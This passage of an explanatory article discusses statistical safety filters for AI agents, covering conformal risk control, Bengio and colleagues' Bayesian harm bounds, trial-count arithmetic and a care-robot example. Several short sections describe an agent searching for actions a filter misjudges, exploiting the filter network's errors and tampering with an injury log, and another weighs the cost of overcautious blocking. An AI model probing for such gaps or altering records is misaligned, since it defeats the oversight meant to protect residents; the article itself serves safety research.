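| 98 or fewer | no setting qualifies |
| 99 | 0 |
| 199 | 1 |
| 999 | 9 (*R* of about 0.9%) |
| 9,999 | 99 |

When no setting qualifies, the rule uses the strictest one, which here blocks every action. With enough cases, the guarantee holds no matter how bad the risk scores are, but a filter with useless scores may have to block most actions to meet the limit.

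Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images, limiting the average share of a tumour that the program missed to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, this share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results follow a bell curve, about 45% of the splits were above 10%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the average over splits, so a hospital that calibrates its program once could exceed the limit.

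The average also includes the actions that the filter blocks. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the filter allows 100, of which 10 are harmful, the average loss is 1%, but 10% of the allowed actions are harmful. That share may rise when the filter becomes stricter, because a stricter setting may block mostly harmless actions.

The proof requires that no case's loss rises as the filter becomes stricter. A designer therefore can't simply add the harm done by blocking to the loss, as when a resident gets up alone because the robot refused to help. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the real average loss can come close to the maximum, whatever the limit. Their remedy is to replace each loss with the worst loss at that setting or any stricter one. With this remedy, however, no setting qualifies if blocking everything would cause an average loss above the limit.

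*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this remedy with a less pessimistic one that corrects only the average and omits the allowance for the next case. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead proves a guarantee for methods that are stable, which roughly means that one extra case hardly changes the result.

### Three million trials

Rare harm is hard to bound from experience alone. If each action independently has a probability *p* of doing harm, the chance that *n* actions pass without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

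(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

A hundred harmless trials are therefore consistent with a risk of up to about 3%, and a thousand with a risk of up to about 0.3%. Supporting a claim that the risk is below one in a million takes about three million harmless trials. A robot that assists with ten walks a night would need more than 800 years to complete them. A thousand such robots could complete them in 300 nights, provided their software stayed the same throughout.

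A system whose risk is one in a million would usually fail this test, since its chance of getting through three million trials without harm is only 5%. To pass 95% of the time, a system would need a risk of about one in 58 million. A single accident raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

After 99 harmless cases, conformal risk control gives a limit of 1%, while the 3/*n* rule gives 3%. The 1% limit applies to the average over all sets of 99 cases the designer might have drawn, including those in which harm appears and the filter becomes stricter. The 3% is a 95% confidence limit, so it is more useful to someone worried about having drawn a sample with unusually few harmful cases.

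Designers can reduce the number of trials needed by combining safeguards. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million, and testing each takes only about 3,000 trials. But if a power cut disables both once in 10,000 cases, the risk of both failing is at least 100 times higher, and 3,000 trials have only about a one in four chance of including a power cut.

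A theory can also substitute for trials. If the chance of a fatal fall is below one in a million under every plausible theory of the corridor, the shortlist rule can give that bound after a few dozen walks. Confidence in the bound then comes mostly from the designer's choice of theories and priors.

### If the true theory is missing

That choice matters because both of the 2024 guarantees require the true theory to be on the list, and any theory that a computer can handle simplifies the world. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin. Suppose the coin is fair, but the filter considers only two theories, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, and each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5. The filter would then rate one false theory as more than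 10¹⁷ times as probable as the other, and later tosses would keep reversing which one it rated higher, without end.

Bengio and colleagues answer that with independent data, the posterior still settles on the theories closest to the truth, even if it keeps shifting between them. This helps if those theories are also roughly right about the harm. But a theory can predict ordinary days well and still be wrong about a rare accident, because rare accidents have little effect on how well the theory fits the data. Bengio and colleagues also hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong.

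### New cases and agents that search for gaps

Conformal risk control avoids this objection, but like the recalibration of language models, it requires new cases to resemble the old ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some kinds of change. The shortlist rule can be used even if the world changes, provided the true theory describes the change.

An agent may also search for actions that the filter misjudges. If a filter misses one harmful action in a thousand, and an agent tries a thousand independent variants, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. In principle, the shortlist rule withstands such a search because its bound covers every possible action at once. But the rule needs exact posteriors, which a real-world filter would have to estimate with a neural network. How to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit that network's errors is an open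 problem, according to Bengio and colleagues.

### Which events count as harm?

Someone has to define harm before any of these methods can be used. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) notes that formal guarantees for filters on language models are hard to give because "harmful behavior" has no natural specification. The 2024 filter treats harm as an event that happens or doesn't, so a bruise and a death count the same unless each has its own threshold. Conformal risk control can assign them different losses, but a designer has to choose those losses.

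Bengio and colleagues suggest writing the definition of harm in ordinary language and treating each reading of it as a separate theory. The filter then wouldn't have to rely on one reading too early. Suppose one theory says that harm occurs when a resident is hurt, and another says that it occurs when the log records an injury. As long as the log is accurate, no observation can distinguish the two theories, so both stay on the shortlist if α is small enough. If the first theory also counts tampering with the log as harm, the filter can block the first attempt to tamper.

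The drawback is that every decision depends on the strictest plausible reading of harm. If one reading counts any embarrassment as harm, data on falls will never rule that reading out, and the robot may be unable to offer either the walk or the bedpan. This resembles the problem of fanaticism among moral theories, although here a theory needs a minimum of support before it can dominate. Scientist AI doesn't remove the difficulty, because Bengio and colleagues don't promise convergence on moral truth, and the designers still have to list the harmful outcomes.

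### The cost of blocking

A filter that blocks everything is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Suppose each walk down the polished corridor is worth 2 units to the resident and a fall does 100 units of harm. At the average risk of 1.13%, a walk has a net value of 0.87 units, so blocking 10,000 walks gives up 8,700 units. If the floor is like ice, each walk loses 28 units on average, so blocking it prevents a loss far larger than the 0.87 units given up at average risk.

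The robot would soon learn from experience which theory is right, but it gets no experience if the filter blocks every walk. Bengio and colleagues suggest learning from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. If a nurse walks residents down the corridor 20 times without a fall, the posterior of the ice theory drops from 2% to about 0.002%, and that of the slippery theory from 8% to 4%. With α at 0.05, the chance of harm that the filter uses then falls from 4% to 0.5%, so it allows the walk. With α at 0.01, it falls only from 30% to 4%, and the nurse would need 57 walks without a fall before the filter allowed the walk. The residents bear the risk during these demonstrations, although the nurse may be better than the robot at noticing a slippery floor.

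Comparing an action's risk with that of the alternative also helps. Suppose a resident has a 20% chance of falling if the robot walks with her, but a 40% chance if it refuses and she gets up alone. A filter that blocks any action with a risk above 10% would block the walk and double her risk. The formula in Scientist AI subtracts the risk of doing nothing, so it would allow the walk, but only if the Predictor has a good estimate of what residents do when the robot refuses to help.
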